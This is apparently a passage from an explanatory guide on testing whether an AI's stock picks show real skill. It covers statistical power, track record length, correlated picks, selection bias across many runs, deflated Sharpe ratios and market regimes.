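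**A late start date** can also hide losses. A portfolio that loses 10% in its first two months and then gains 15% is up 3.5% overall. If the tester decides afterwards that those two months were a trial period, the published record begins with a 15% gain. The record should therefore start at the first timestamped entry. If the tester changes the model or the prompt, the old record should stay public beside the new one.

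## How many picks and how many years does a record need?

A complete, timestamped log records what an AI recommended and when. Luck is easier to rule out when the AI's edge is large relative to the noise in its returns and when the track record is long. Even a good stock picker's edge is usually so small relative to the noise that a convincing test takes decades.

### The basic rule

Suppose an AI's picks have a true alpha of 3% a year, with a volatility of 6%, so the information ratio is 0.5. In a single year, the measured alpha will typically miss the true one by about 6 percentage points. Over several years, some of the good and bad luck cancels out, and the typical error of the yearly average (its standard error) shrinks to 6% divided by the square root of the number of years. The t-statistic is the measured alpha divided by that standard error:

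*t = alpha / (volatility of alpha / √years) = information ratio × √years*

By convention, a result is statistically significant if *t* is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens 5% of the time when the true alpha is zero. If the true ratio is 0.5, the average *t* reaches 1.96 after (1.96 / 0.5)² = 15.4 years.

But 15 years is enough for only about half of such AIs, because the other half will have had below-average luck. The chance that a test detects a real edge is its *power*, and researchers often aim for 80%. That requires an average *t* of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, since a bell-shaped variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. For a ratio of 0.5, this takes (2.80 / 0.5)² = 31 years.

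| True information ratio | Years until *t* averages 1.96 | Years for 80% power | Power after 1 year | Power after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 126 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 | 7% | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 17% | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 52% | 99% |

Measuring returns more often barely shortens the record a tester needs. In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado (2017) calculated that a record with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 must cover 2.90 years with monthly returns, 2.75 with weekly returns or 2.71 with daily returns before a tester can be 95% confident that the true ratio is above zero. Daily data give a better estimate of volatility, but the average return over a year depends only on the portfolio's value at the start and end.

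Testing only for a positive alpha shortens the test a little, because it lowers the significance threshold from 1.96 to 1.645. According to Pav's *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, the number of years this one-sided test needs for 50% power is about 2.7 divided by the square of the true Sharpe ratio. A fund manager whose investors run the test after one year therefore needs a true ratio of about 1.6, which Pav considers very good, to have an even chance of passing. The tester should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the results. In *Testing Sharpe ratio*, Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019) found that a Sharpe ratio of about 0.9 was significant at the 90% level after 500 trading days in a one-sided test, but only after 800, more than a year later, in a two-sided one.

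### What a short record can and can't tell you

After one year, an AI with a true information ratio of 0.5 has a 7% chance of showing a significantly positive alpha, compared with 2.5% for an AI with no skill. Failing to reach significance is therefore almost no evidence that an AI lacks skill. The skilled AI also has a 31% chance of a negative alpha in its first year and a 13% chance of a negative average alpha over five years.

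A success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it overstates the AI's skill. To be significant after one year, the measured ratio has to be at least 1.96, about four times the true value. Among the 7% of records that reach that threshold, the ratio averages about 2.4. Anyone who expects that performance to continue will probably be disappointed, even though the AI has some skill.

*Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* (O'Connor, 2024) points out that low power can also make a significant result less likely to be true. Suppose 1,000 AIs each have a one-year record, and 100 of them have a ratio of 0.5 while the rest have no skill. About 7 of the skilled AIs and 23 of the others will show a significantly positive alpha, so only about a quarter of those that pass have any skill. After 31 years, about 80 skilled AIs and 23 unskilled ones would pass, and 78% of those that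 pass would have skill. It is therefore a mistake to read a p-value as the probability that there is no skill. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this among five common errors in judging investment records, along with ignoring power and minimum sample length.

A short record is much better at refuting extravagant claims than at detecting a small alpha. Suppose a vendor advertises an alpha of 20% a year, with a volatility of 10%. After two years, the standard error is 10% / √2 = 7.1%, so a measured alpha below 8.4% is significantly worse than the advertised figure. If the true alpha is zero, the chance of such a result is 88%. Two years is still far too short to find out whether an AI has an alpha of 2%.

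### How long for a Sharpe ratio?

Many published records give a Sharpe ratio but not an alpha. The same reasoning applies, with a correction because the tester also has to estimate the volatility. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the standard error for independent, bell-shaped returns:

*standard error = √((1 + SR² / 2) / n)*

Here *n* is the number of returns, and SR is the Sharpe ratio for one period, not for a year. A yearly ratio of 1 equals a monthly ratio of 1 / √12 = 0.289. After 36 months, the standard error is 0.170 for the monthly ratio, or 0.59 for the yearly one, so the 95% interval around a measured yearly ratio of 1 runs from about -0.15 to 2.15.

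Real returns often have more extreme values than a bell curve, and the bad extremes may be larger than the good ones. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, allowed for both in a formula for the *minimum track record length*, the number of returns a tester needs before concluding that the true ratio is above some threshold SR\*:

*n = 1 + (1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²) × (z / (SR − SR\*))²*

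*Skew* is negative when large losses are more common than equally large gains. *Kurtosis* measures how often extreme returns occur and is 3 for a bell curve. For 95% confidence in a one-sided test, *z* is 1.645.

If monthly returns are normally distributed with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 (0.289 monthly) and the threshold is zero, the first bracket is 1 + 0.289² / 2 = 1.042, and the second is (1.645 / 0.289)² = 32.5. The minimum is 1 + 1.042 × 32.5 = 34.8, or about 35 months. With a skew of -0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, another case that López de Prado calculated, the minimum rises to 43 months.

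The formula uses the measured ratio, which can differ from the true one. An AI whose true ratio is 1 has only about an even chance of a measured ratio of 1 or more after 35 months, so a test with 80% power takes about six years. The threshold affects the required length even more. A ratio above zero means only that the AI beat Treasury bills, which an index fund does in most long periods. Showing that the true ratio is above 0.5 when the measured ratio is 1 takes 11.4 years in the bell-shaped case and 14.2 years in the skewed case.

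A short record may not show skew in the returns. Pav gives the example of a hedge fund that secretly sells insurance and has had no claims for five years. Its average return looks good, and the formula can't correct for skew that hasn't yet appeared in the data. An AI that earns small, steady gains by selling options would produce the same kind of record, so the tester has to look at the AI's holdings.

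Correlation between one month's return and the next is also a problem. Lo found that it could overstate a hedge fund's yearly Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%. Pav's approximate correction multiplies the t-statistic by √((1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between one period's return and the next. With a correlation of 0.2, a *t* of 2.0 becomes 1.6, and the record must be 1.5 times as long to reach the same *t*. Portfolios of large, heavily traded stocks usually have little of this correlation, but portfolios of rarely traded stocks can have a lot, because their prices react late.

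If you want to know whether the AI has a better Sharpe ratio than an index fund, compare the two directly over the same months. O'Connor emphasizes that the power of this comparison depends strongly on the correlation between the two portfolios. When the monthly ratios are small, the standard error of the difference between the yearly ratios is roughly:

*√(2 × (1 − correlation) / years)*

Suppose the AI's true ratio is 0.3 higher than the fund's. A test needs about 87 years of data to reach 80% power if the correlation is 0.5, but only about 9 if it is 0.95, because most of the luck then affects both portfolios equally and drops out of the difference. O'Connor criticizes Ledoit and Wolf (2008) for demonstrating their test on two hedge funds with ten years of data and a correlation of zero. By the formula above, the true ratios would have had to differ by about 1.25 for the test to have 80%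 power.

### Counting picks instead of years

A log with hundreds of picks seems to contain much more evidence than a few yearly returns. Suppose the average pick beats the benchmark by 0.5% over a month, and the standard deviation of a single pick's relative return is 10%. If the picks are independent, 80% power takes:

*(2.80 × 10% / 0.5%)² ≈ 3,100 picks*

At 50 picks a month, collecting that many takes a little over five years. Testing a hit rate takes a similar amount of data. If an unskilled AI would be right half the time, it takes about 780 independent picks to detect a true hit rate of 55%, and about 4,900 to detect one of 52%. A record of 14 right out of 20 is a 70% hit rate, but coin flips would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

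Stock picks are rarely independent, though. An AI that likes chipmakers will buy several at once, and they will all suffer from the same bad news. If every pair of picks in a month has the same correlation, the effective number of picks is:

*N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)*

This is the formula used earlier to count the independent opinions among three chatbots. With a correlation of only 0.05, 50 picks are equivalent to 50 / 3.45 = 14.5 independent picks. The test now takes 3,100 / 14.5, or about 215 months, which is 18 years rather than five.

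Each additional pick per month helps less than the one before. With a correlation of 0.05 between picks, the effective number of independent picks cannot exceed 1 / 0.05 = 20, however many stocks the AI picks. A thousand picks a month count as 19.6 independent picks, and the test still takes 13 years.

The example plan in the previous section allowed at most 20 positions and set a review after two years. With 20 new picks a month and the same edge, noise and correlation as above, the plan would have about a 12% chance of a significant result by then. Two years is too short to confirm an edge of this size, but it is still a reasonable time to check for broken rules, excessive trading costs or a very large loss.

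And 0.5% a month is a large edge. At 0.2% a month, or 2.4% a year, the 18 years become more than 110.

### Overlapping holding periods

Scores are also correlated over time. An AI that makes a new 20-day forecast every day produces about 252 scores a year for each stock, but consecutive scores cover almost the same days. A year contains fewer than 13 separate 20-day periods. Treating the 252 scores as independent can make the t-statistic about √20, or 4.5, times too large, so a *t* of 0.5 could look like 2.2.

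The simplest remedy for overlapping picks is to put all the open picks into one portfolio and calculate its return each day. Each day's market movement then counts only once in the test, however many picks are open. This is also how an investor would experience the results.

If you would rather score picks separately, you can avoid the overlap by starting them all on the same day each month and averaging each month's picks into one number. In the example with 50 correlated picks a month, three years produce 1,800 picks. Treating them all as independent gives an average *t* of 2.1, which looks significant, but the correct calculation, using the 36 monthly averages, gives 1.1. *Clustered standard errors*, which most statistics programs can calculate, do much the same without averaging, by accounting for correlation between picks from the same date.

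Clustering by date doesn't account for overlap between the holding periods of picks made on different dates. Standard errors that adjust for correlation over time can, but Ledoit and Wolf note that these don't always work well in small samples and suggest a bootstrap instead. For a log of picks, the usual kind of bootstrap draws random blocks of consecutive days from the record, thousands of times, to see how much the result varies. The blocks should be at least as long as the holding period. A year of data contains few separate blocks, and no statistical method can make up for that.

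### What edge is plausible?

The required length depends strongly on the size of the edge, so a tester needs some idea of what edge to expect. Professional investors are the obvious comparison. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross‐Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied actively managed US stock funds. Weighted by size, the funds' combined holdings nearly matched the market portfolio. From 1984 to 2006, they trailed what their exposures would have earned by 0.8 percentage points a year, according to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*. That shortfall is close to the funds' fees.

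Some managers could be excellent even if the average is near zero. To look for them, Fama and French compared the spread of the funds' alphas with the spread luck alone would produce. Cochrane explains the logic in notes on the study. If a fund's return varies by 6% from year to year, its nine-year average will vary by 6% / √9 = 2 percentage points by luck alone. If the averages of many such funds are more spread out than that, some of the funds must differ in skill.

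Fama and French found that few funds had enough skill to cover their costs. When they added the funds' expenses back, they found evidence of skill among the very best funds and of negative skill among the very worst. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) used another method and estimated that 75% of funds had an alpha of zero after expenses, and that almost no skilled funds remained by 2006.

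These studies may understate skill. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that Fama and French's method can fail to detect any skill even when some funds have large positive alphas. They also show that a competing method, which had found more skill, often detects skill when there is none. Large edges after costs seem to be rare among mutual funds, but they may exist.

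Analysts' recommendations are closer to what a chatbot produces. *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2001) tested portfolios of US stocks based on analysts' average ratings. Buying the best-rated stocks and betting against the worst-rated, with daily updates, earned abnormal returns of more than 4% a year before costs. But the strategies needed so much trading that the return after costs was not reliably above zero.

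An alpha of 1% to 4% a year is therefore a sensible range for planning. In Wang's replay of US markets, a one-year alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. With that much noise, a record needs about 25 years to have an 80% chance of detecting an alpha of 4%, 100 years for 2% and 400 years for 1%.

Human records are only a starting point, because an AI can read far more documents than an analyst and act on them within minutes. If an AI had a true information ratio of 2, a couple of years of results would easily confirm it. But other traders have AI too, which may reduce its advantage. A tester who plans a trial around a vendor's promised ratio of 2 will learn very little if the true ratio is 0.5.

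A tester can also shorten the test by reducing the noise, which is the volatility of alpha. A portfolio with an alpha of 2% needs about 125 years for 80% power if that volatility is 8%, and about 31 years if it is 4%. Holding more stocks, limiting the size of each position and matching the benchmark's sector weights all reduce the noise, but they may also reduce the alpha if the AI's skill lies in choosing sectors or in knowing which picks deserve the most money.

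### When thousands of scores help

An AI can score every stock in a large market each evening, as Chen and Pu's chatbot did with about 1,000 companies. Human analysts can't do this. Using all of those scores is the best hope of a faster test. A portfolio of the top 20 leaves out most of the evidence, because the scores for the other 980 or so stocks can also be checked against what those stocks did next.

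The information coefficient, the correlation between scores and later returns, uses all of them. With 1,000 independent stocks and no skill, one month's coefficient would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1 / √1,000 = 0.032. Suppose the AI's true coefficient is 0.02. Then 80% power takes:

*(2.80 × 0.032 / 0.02)² ≈ 20 months*

This is far shorter than the times for a 20-stock portfolio, but it assumes the stocks are independent. If the AI gives high scores to technology companies, its coefficient will be high in months when technology stocks do well and low in months when they do badly. If this raises the coefficient's standard deviation from 0.032 to 0.1, the test takes 196 months, or more than 16 years.

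Scoring thousands of stocks therefore helps most when the tester first removes the parts of the scores and returns that come from the market, sector and style. The picks are then much closer to separate bets. If the correlation between picks is 0.01 rather than 0.05, 500 picks a month count as 83 separate bets instead of 19. In the earlier example with an edge of 0.5% a month, that cuts the test to about three years. The AI also needs an edge across the whole list. If it scores 30 companies accurately but only guesses about another 970, including those 970 will lower its coefficient.

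Scoring more often helps only if the forecasts are short. A new one-day forecast provides a new test each day, but a daily update of a one-year forecast mostly repeats the previous day's forecast.

### Why extra runs don't replace extra years

Running the same AI 100 times a day produces 100 records, but all of them go through the same market. For the average of several runs, the two kinds of noise combine as follows:

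*variance of measured alpha = market noise² / years + model noise² / (runs × years)*

In Wang's tests, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. If the results are normally distributed, model noise has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If market noise has a standard deviation of 7 points a year, the standard error after one year is 8.4 points with one run, 7.3 with five and 7.0 with 100. The first few extra runs are worthwhile, but after that nearly all the remaining error comes from market noise. Four years with one run would reduce the standard error to 4.2 points.

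A tester can still use many runs to find out quickly whether a new prompt makes the AI trade less or hold more cash. If the old and new prompts run on the same days, the market noise is the same for both and largely cancels out. But if the new prompt leads the AI to choose different stocks, the difference in returns will again depend on what those stocks happened to do.

Testing the AI on other countries' stocks is more useful than rerunning it with more random seeds, because Japanese and European stocks face partly different news. Markets tend to fall together in a crisis, so the records are not fully independent, and the tester should compare each one with a local benchmark before combining them.

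### Checking the record early

Few people will wait 15 years before looking at the results, but checking repeatedly and stopping as soon as *t* passes 1.96 makes a significant result more likely to be luck. An AI with no skill has a 5% chance of crossing that threshold in either direction at a single check. Its chance of crossing at least once rises to 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 25% with 20. If the checks never end, it is certain to cross eventually. The p-value that Barton and colleagues watched, for example, moved out of significance and back again.

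The minimum track record length can encourage this mistake. Bernardini and de Castro (2021), in *Is it a great Autonomous Trading Strategy or you are just fooling yourself*, recommend running a trading robot in a real-time simulation for at least 30 trading days and until its record is long enough for its measured Sharpe ratio. But the required length depends on the results so far, so a lucky start shortens it. If daily returns follow a bell curve, a robot with a measured yearly Sharpe ratio of 5 passes after only six weeks. A robot that doesn't pass by then can still pass on any later day, which raises the overall risk of a false success well above 5%.

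One solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and require a higher *t*-statistic at each one. For five equally spaced checks, requiring *t* to be beyond 2.41 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. An AI with a large edge may pass early, but one with a small edge is less likely to pass by the end than it would be with a single test at 1.96.

A tester who wants to look whenever they like can use a test that is valid at any stopping time. One version works like a series of imaginary bets:

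1. Start with $1 of imaginary money.
2. Before each month, bet 20% of it that the AI's picks will beat the median of many random portfolios, matched as in the random-choice test.
3. If they do, add the stake. If they don't, subtract it.
4. Declare evidence of skill if the money ever reaches $20.

If the matching is good, an AI with no skill has a 50% chance of winning each month, whatever happened before. The bets are then fair, so the money is worth $1 on average at any time. Suppose the tester stops when the money reaches $20. If more than one record in 20 reached that amount, the average would exceed $1, which is impossible with fair bets. The chance of a false success is therefore at most 5%, even if the tester checks every month forever. Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality.

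The test still takes about 12 years on average if the AI beats the median random portfolio in 60% of months, which corresponds to an information ratio of about 0.9. The logarithm of the money then grows by an average of 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) = 0.020 a month, and it has to reach ln(20) = 3.0, which takes about 150 months. A version that bets on the size of each month's gain or loss, not just its direction, can be faster. The tester can also change the stake from month to month, as long as they log each bet before the month begins.

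## What if the record is the best of many?

The tests in the previous section work for a record chosen before its results were known, but they can fail badly for one chosen because of its results, as an old fraud shows.

The Economist's *False hope* (2015) describes a promoter who picks a stock at random and emails 100,000 people, telling half that it will rise over the next week and half that it will fall. Each week after that, the promoter writes only to those who received the correct forecast, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, about 98 people have received ten correct forecasts in a row. Someone guessing would have only one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right, so the 98 may be ready to hand over their savings.

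The 98 records would pass any check of dates and hashes, because every email arrived before the outcome and no recipient's set of forecasts has a gap. But the recipients can't see the other 99,902 records.

An honest tester can produce the same evidence by accident, as with the 32 unskilled prompts in the earlier example. A company that launches a product based on the best of many such prompts may not mean to deceive anyone, but its customers are in the same position as the 98 people.

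Bailey and colleagues compare hiding failed attempts to the promoter's fraud. They suggest asking for a record long enough to make the scheme too expensive, since each extra forecast doubles the number of recipients needed. It takes about a million recipients to produce one who has seen 20 correct forecasts. But emails cost almost nothing, and an extra paper portfolio costs little.

### How good will the best record look?

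Suppose *N* systems have no skill, and each has a one-year record. Each measured Sharpe ratio then varies around zero with a standard error of about 1. Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the average value of the highest one:

*expected best ≈ 0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))*

A normally distributed variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below *z*(*p*) with probability *p*. For 10 records, *z*(0.9) = 1.28 and *z*(0.963) = 1.79, so the expected best is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57. For 100 records, it is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53.

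For records of other lengths, divide by the square root of the number of years:

| Records without skill | 3 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

With more than about 25 one-year records, the expected best exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for a single record. The same figures apply to information ratios if every true alpha is zero.

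### When the records are similar

The formula assumes the records are independent. Records of AI picks usually aren't, because the models often buy the same stocks. Pav (2019) explains in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* that the highest of several ratios tends to be lower when they are more correlated, just as it would be with fewer ratios.

If every pair of records has the same correlation, you can multiply the expected best by √(1 − correlation). With 100 one-year records and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 2.53 to 1.79, which is about what 16 independent records would give. The effective *N* is therefore 16. (The earlier formula for the effective number of picks would give 2, but it applies to averages and greatly understates the effect of choosing the best.)

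A simulation by Bailey and colleagues shows how much similarity between versions can matter. They generated about four years of random daily prices and tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying details such as the entry day and the holding period. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9 for 8,800 independent versions and 1.27 for about 100. The figure of 100 is only a rough estimate because it comes from one simulation, but many of the versions must have made nearly the same trades.

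Testers can estimate the effective *N* by grouping similar records. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) does this with a clustering program and treats each group as one trial. But the tester has to decide how similar two records must be to share a group, and a looser standard produces fewer groups, which makes the best record look better. It is safer to also report the result with every record counted separately.

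### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this reasoning into a test. It needs six inputs: the winner's Sharpe ratio, the number of returns in its record, their skew and kurtosis, the number of trials, and the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The calculation has two steps:

1. *threshold = √(variance across trials) × expected best of N*
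2. *deflated ratio = Φ((SR − threshold) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²))*

The Sharpe ratios are per period, *n* is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Testers usually require at least 0.95.

Suppose the best of 100 AI portfolios has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3 after 252 trading days. Suppose also that the returns are bell-shaped and the 100 yearly ratios have a standard deviation of 1. If this were the only portfolio, the threshold would be zero and the result would be 0.999. With 100 portfolios, the threshold is 2.53 and the result is 0.68, so the portfolio fails. It would need a ratio of about 4.2 to pass.

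Failing this test is only weak evidence against skill, because the test is very strict. Among 100 independent portfolios with no skill, the chance that the best one reaches 0.95 is well below 1%. A simpler method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% significance level by the number of trials and doesn't need the variance across trials. In this example it requires a ratio of about 3.3 and keeps the overall chance of a false success to at most 5%. Pav notes that it is too cautious when the records are correlated.

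*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applies the deflated ratio to rules for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best of 901 rules had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated ratio of 0.423, no better than you would expect from the best of 901 rules without skill.

The deflated ratio can't detect hindsight. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, deliberately gave one strategy access to future prices. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and easily passed the deflated ratio test.

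### White's reality check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed a test that doesn't assume independence. Instead of a few summary figures, it needs the full series of returns for every candidate and for the benchmark, over the same dates. To compare AI portfolios, it works like this:

1. For each candidate, subtract the benchmark's return from the portfolio's return each day, and average the differences. Note the highest average.
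2. Draw random blocks of consecutive days from the record until you have a new history of the same length. Use the same days for every candidate, which preserves the correlations between them.
3. Calculate each candidate's average in the new history and subtract its average in the real one. This simulates a world in which no candidate has an edge. Note the highest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
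5. Find the share of these 1,000 results that are at least as high as the real best.

That share is the p-value for the best candidate.

White tried 3,654 models for forecasting the next day's return on the S&P 500 and tested them on data from June 1991 to May 1994. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when treated as the only one tried, which is close to what some researchers would accept. The p-value rose to 0.367 when White took all 3,654 models into account.

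Candidates that are much worse than the benchmark can make the reality check too conservative. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) describes a later version, Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, as less conservative. Pav points out that a low p-value from tests like these is evidence that at least one candidate is good, but that candidate isn't necessarily the winner.

### What counts as a trial?

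Both tests depend on an honest count of trials. A version counts as a trial if someone would have published it or built on it had it done better. Trials can therefore include abandoned prompts, rejected models, extra seeds and alternative start dates.

Suppose a company tries four prompts on five models with three seeds each and follows all 60 portfolios for a year. It then publishes a comparison of the five models, using the best portfolio for each. A reader who sees five records would expect the best one to have a ratio of about 1.2 by luck alone. If the portfolios are independent, the expected ratio for the best of all 60 is 2.3.

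AI agents make it easier to lose count of how many strategies have been tested. Gencay notes that an agent can run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results, so he built a system that logged every strategy its agent tested and used the log to set the threshold that strategies had to meet. The agent searched with two language models and tried up to 100 strategies at a time. The tests rejected every strategy it found, but passive benchmark portfolios passed, which shows that the tests could be passed.

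### Mutual funds that started in private

Trading with real money doesn't prevent this problem. Some mutual fund companies start several funds privately with their own money, a practice known as *incubation*, and later open some of them to the public. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. Once they opened to the public, they attracted more money than other new funds but no longer outperformed.

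Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a study covering 1996 to 2005, which found that companies had incubated almost a quarter of new funds. One company started about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors then put more than $2 billion into that fund, and its later performance was mediocre.

These were forward records of real trades, so neither hindsight nor imaginary prices can explain the good early returns. Selection is the most likely explanation for most of the reversal, though not the only one. *Star Creation*, a paper on incubation, notes that some companies also subsidized their private funds and stopped once the funds were on sale. *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* (Shirley and Stark, 2016) confirmed that incubated funds did better on average, by up to 3.41% a year, but also found that many of the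 released funds had done badly in private.

Evans also found that filtering funds by age or by the date they received a ticker symbol removes the bias from fund databases, but leaving out small funds doesn't. For an AI record, the equivalent of the ticker date is the day its owner first announced it publicly. Earlier results may be real, but outsiders can't tell how many other records the owner was keeping.

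### AI leaderboards

A typical live leaderboard runs many models once each for a few weeks or months, and the winner gets most of the publicity. Focusing on the winner adds selection bias to the problem with single live runs that Zhang and colleagues describe.

Suppose ten models with no skill compete for three months, and each model's alpha has a volatility of 10% a year. Luck will typically move each model's three-month result by 5 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best model will beat its benchmark by about 8 points on average, which could appear in a headline as an annualized figure of more than 30%. The worst will trail by about as much, so even a gap of 16 points between first and last isn't evidence that the models differ in skill.

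Now suppose one of the ten has a true information ratio of 1, which would be excellent. It would still win only about one contest in five. Part of the luck comes from the random seed, as the gap between identical runs in Wang's replay showed, so rerunning the same contest could produce a different winner.

The average of all the models is more informative than the winner's result, because nobody chose it for being high. If 20 models have an average alpha of zero and one of them has an alpha of 15%, the natural first guess is that this model was lucky.

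### Publishing every run and naming the main test

AQR's *Machine Learning* describes disclosing discarded results as the key to dealing with selection. If a company publishes the daily returns of every run, including the abandoned ones, anyone can apply either test. Publishing only the number of runs is less useful but is enough for a Bonferroni correction.

The tester can also name one main test in advance, for example the alpha of one model with one prompt after two years. The count for that test is 1, however many other portfolios run beside it. In the example with 100 portfolios, the main one needs a yearly ratio of about 1.6 instead of 3.3 in a one-sided test. The tester can still use the others to find ideas for the next test.

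Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, did both. They tested AI models that read company news and gave probabilities for how a stock would move. They logged every version they tried, chose among them using data from the second half of 2025, and fixed their plan with a hash. Their software released the results for January to July 2026 only after that. With 545 versions and 139 days of returns, the threshold for the deflated ratio was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. None of the planned strategies passed after costs.

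Their best signal had an information coefficient of 0.055 in one quarter of 2025 and 0.065 in the next, but only 0.020 in the 2026 test. A change in the market could explain some of the drop, but the second quarter had also influenced the final choice, so it was a weaker confirmation than it seemed. They also looked for conditions under which the signal had worked especially well. Some of these had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 in the 2025 data, but they also failed in 2026.

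### Restarting the clock

The simplest remedy is to choose the system with the best record, freeze it and start a new record, counting only the new results as evidence. Bailey and colleagues praise an early example by Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later.

Suppose 100 AI portfolios have true alphas that average zero and vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Luck adds a standard deviation of 10 points in any one year. After the first year, the best portfolio shows an alpha of about 26%. But luck accounts for most of the differences between the portfolios, so the winner's expected true alpha is only 26% × 2² / (2² + 10²) = 1%. The average results look like this:

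| | Year 1, used to choose | Year 2, after the restart | Both years combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured alpha per year | 26% | 1% | 13% |
| Standard error | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| *t* | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The first year has to stay out of the new record because, as the last column shows, the combined record would pass a one-sided test, which requires a *t* of 1.645, even if the portfolio earned almost nothing extra in the second year. The second year alone is usually enough to show that the true alpha isn't 26%.

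Restarting with only one portfolio may discard a better one that had an unlucky year. The tester can restart the best three instead and apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the required *t* from 1.645 to 2.13.

Dehkordi and colleagues are also starting a new test period. On October 29, 2026, they registered a plan to test their signals on news published after the release of the AI models they used. The period begins on October 22, a week before the registration, so a strict reader might leave out the first week.

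Restarts can become another form of selection. If the winner fails and the tester tries the runner-up, then the next portfolio, each restart is a new trial. Even if no portfolio reflects any skill, 14 independent restarts, each tested at the 5% level, give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. The public log should therefore list every restart.

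## Does a record still count after the market or the model has changed?

A restarted record may need to run for years, and both the market and the AI are likely to change in that time. Share prices may start to fall, other investors may adopt the same strategy, or the vendor may replace the model. The old results remain accurate, but they may be a poor guide to later performance.

### Why one rising market isn't enough

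A *regime* is a stretch of time in which returns, volatility and correlations behave in a broadly stable way. A steady rise with small daily moves is one regime, and a crash in which nearly all stocks fall together is another.

Suppose an AI makes 20 picks a day for 250 trading days, all in a rising market. Its log holds 5,000 picks, but none of them shows how it behaves when prices fall. If its true alpha differs between regimes, the error in estimating its long-run average is roughly:

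*variance of error = variation between regimes² / number of regimes + market noise² / years*

More picks can reduce the second term but not the first. If alpha typically varies by 6 percentage points between regimes, a record from a single regime has a typical error of at least 6 points, even with a million picks.

*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that most published tests of AI trading systems cover six to twelve months of a single market regime. The reported Sharpe ratios for one system, TradingAgents, were 5.60 to 8.21, based on three months of a rising market in early 2024. Testing a strategy over at least one full cycle of rising and falling prices is widely accepted practice among hedge funds, according to *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026), though even a full cycle may include only one fall.

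### When a positive average hides a loss

Suppose an AI has a five-year record with an alpha volatility of 8% a year. The market rose in four of the years and fell in one:

| Market | Years | Alpha per year | Standard error | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 4 | +5% | 4.0% | 1.25 |
| Falling | 1 | -12% | 8.0% | -1.5 |
| Whole record | 5 | +1.6% | 3.6% | 0.45 |

The average alpha of +1.6% is a useful forecast only if the market keeps falling about a fifth of the time. Expected alpha drops to zero if the market falls 29% of the time, and to -0.7% if it falls a third of the time.

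Splitting the record also makes each sample smaller, and none of the three results is statistically significant. Detecting the -12% alpha with 80% probability would take 3.5 years of falling markets, or about 17 years in total if the market falls a fifth of the time. Shorter regimes make the estimates even less precise. Zhu and colleagues split part of their analysis into ten windows of about 43 trading days, with markets ranging from a steady decline to a sharp rise. If alpha volatility is 8%, a yearly alpha estimated from one such window would have a standard error of about 19 points. A table of results by regime is therefore more useful for spotting possible weaknesses than for proving them.

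### Labeling regimes without hindsight

The safest way to label market conditions is to use only information from before the pick. Zhang counted a day as "after a fall" if the Nasdaq-100 index had lost value over roughly the previous month, and as calm otherwise. The three chatbots in his ledger were barely more cautious after a fall. They agreed on "buy" in 95.6% of joint calls, compared with 97.0% in calm markets. The ledger includes only one bear market, the sell-off of October and November 2026, when the index fell 19.7% and Nvidia fell 47.1%.

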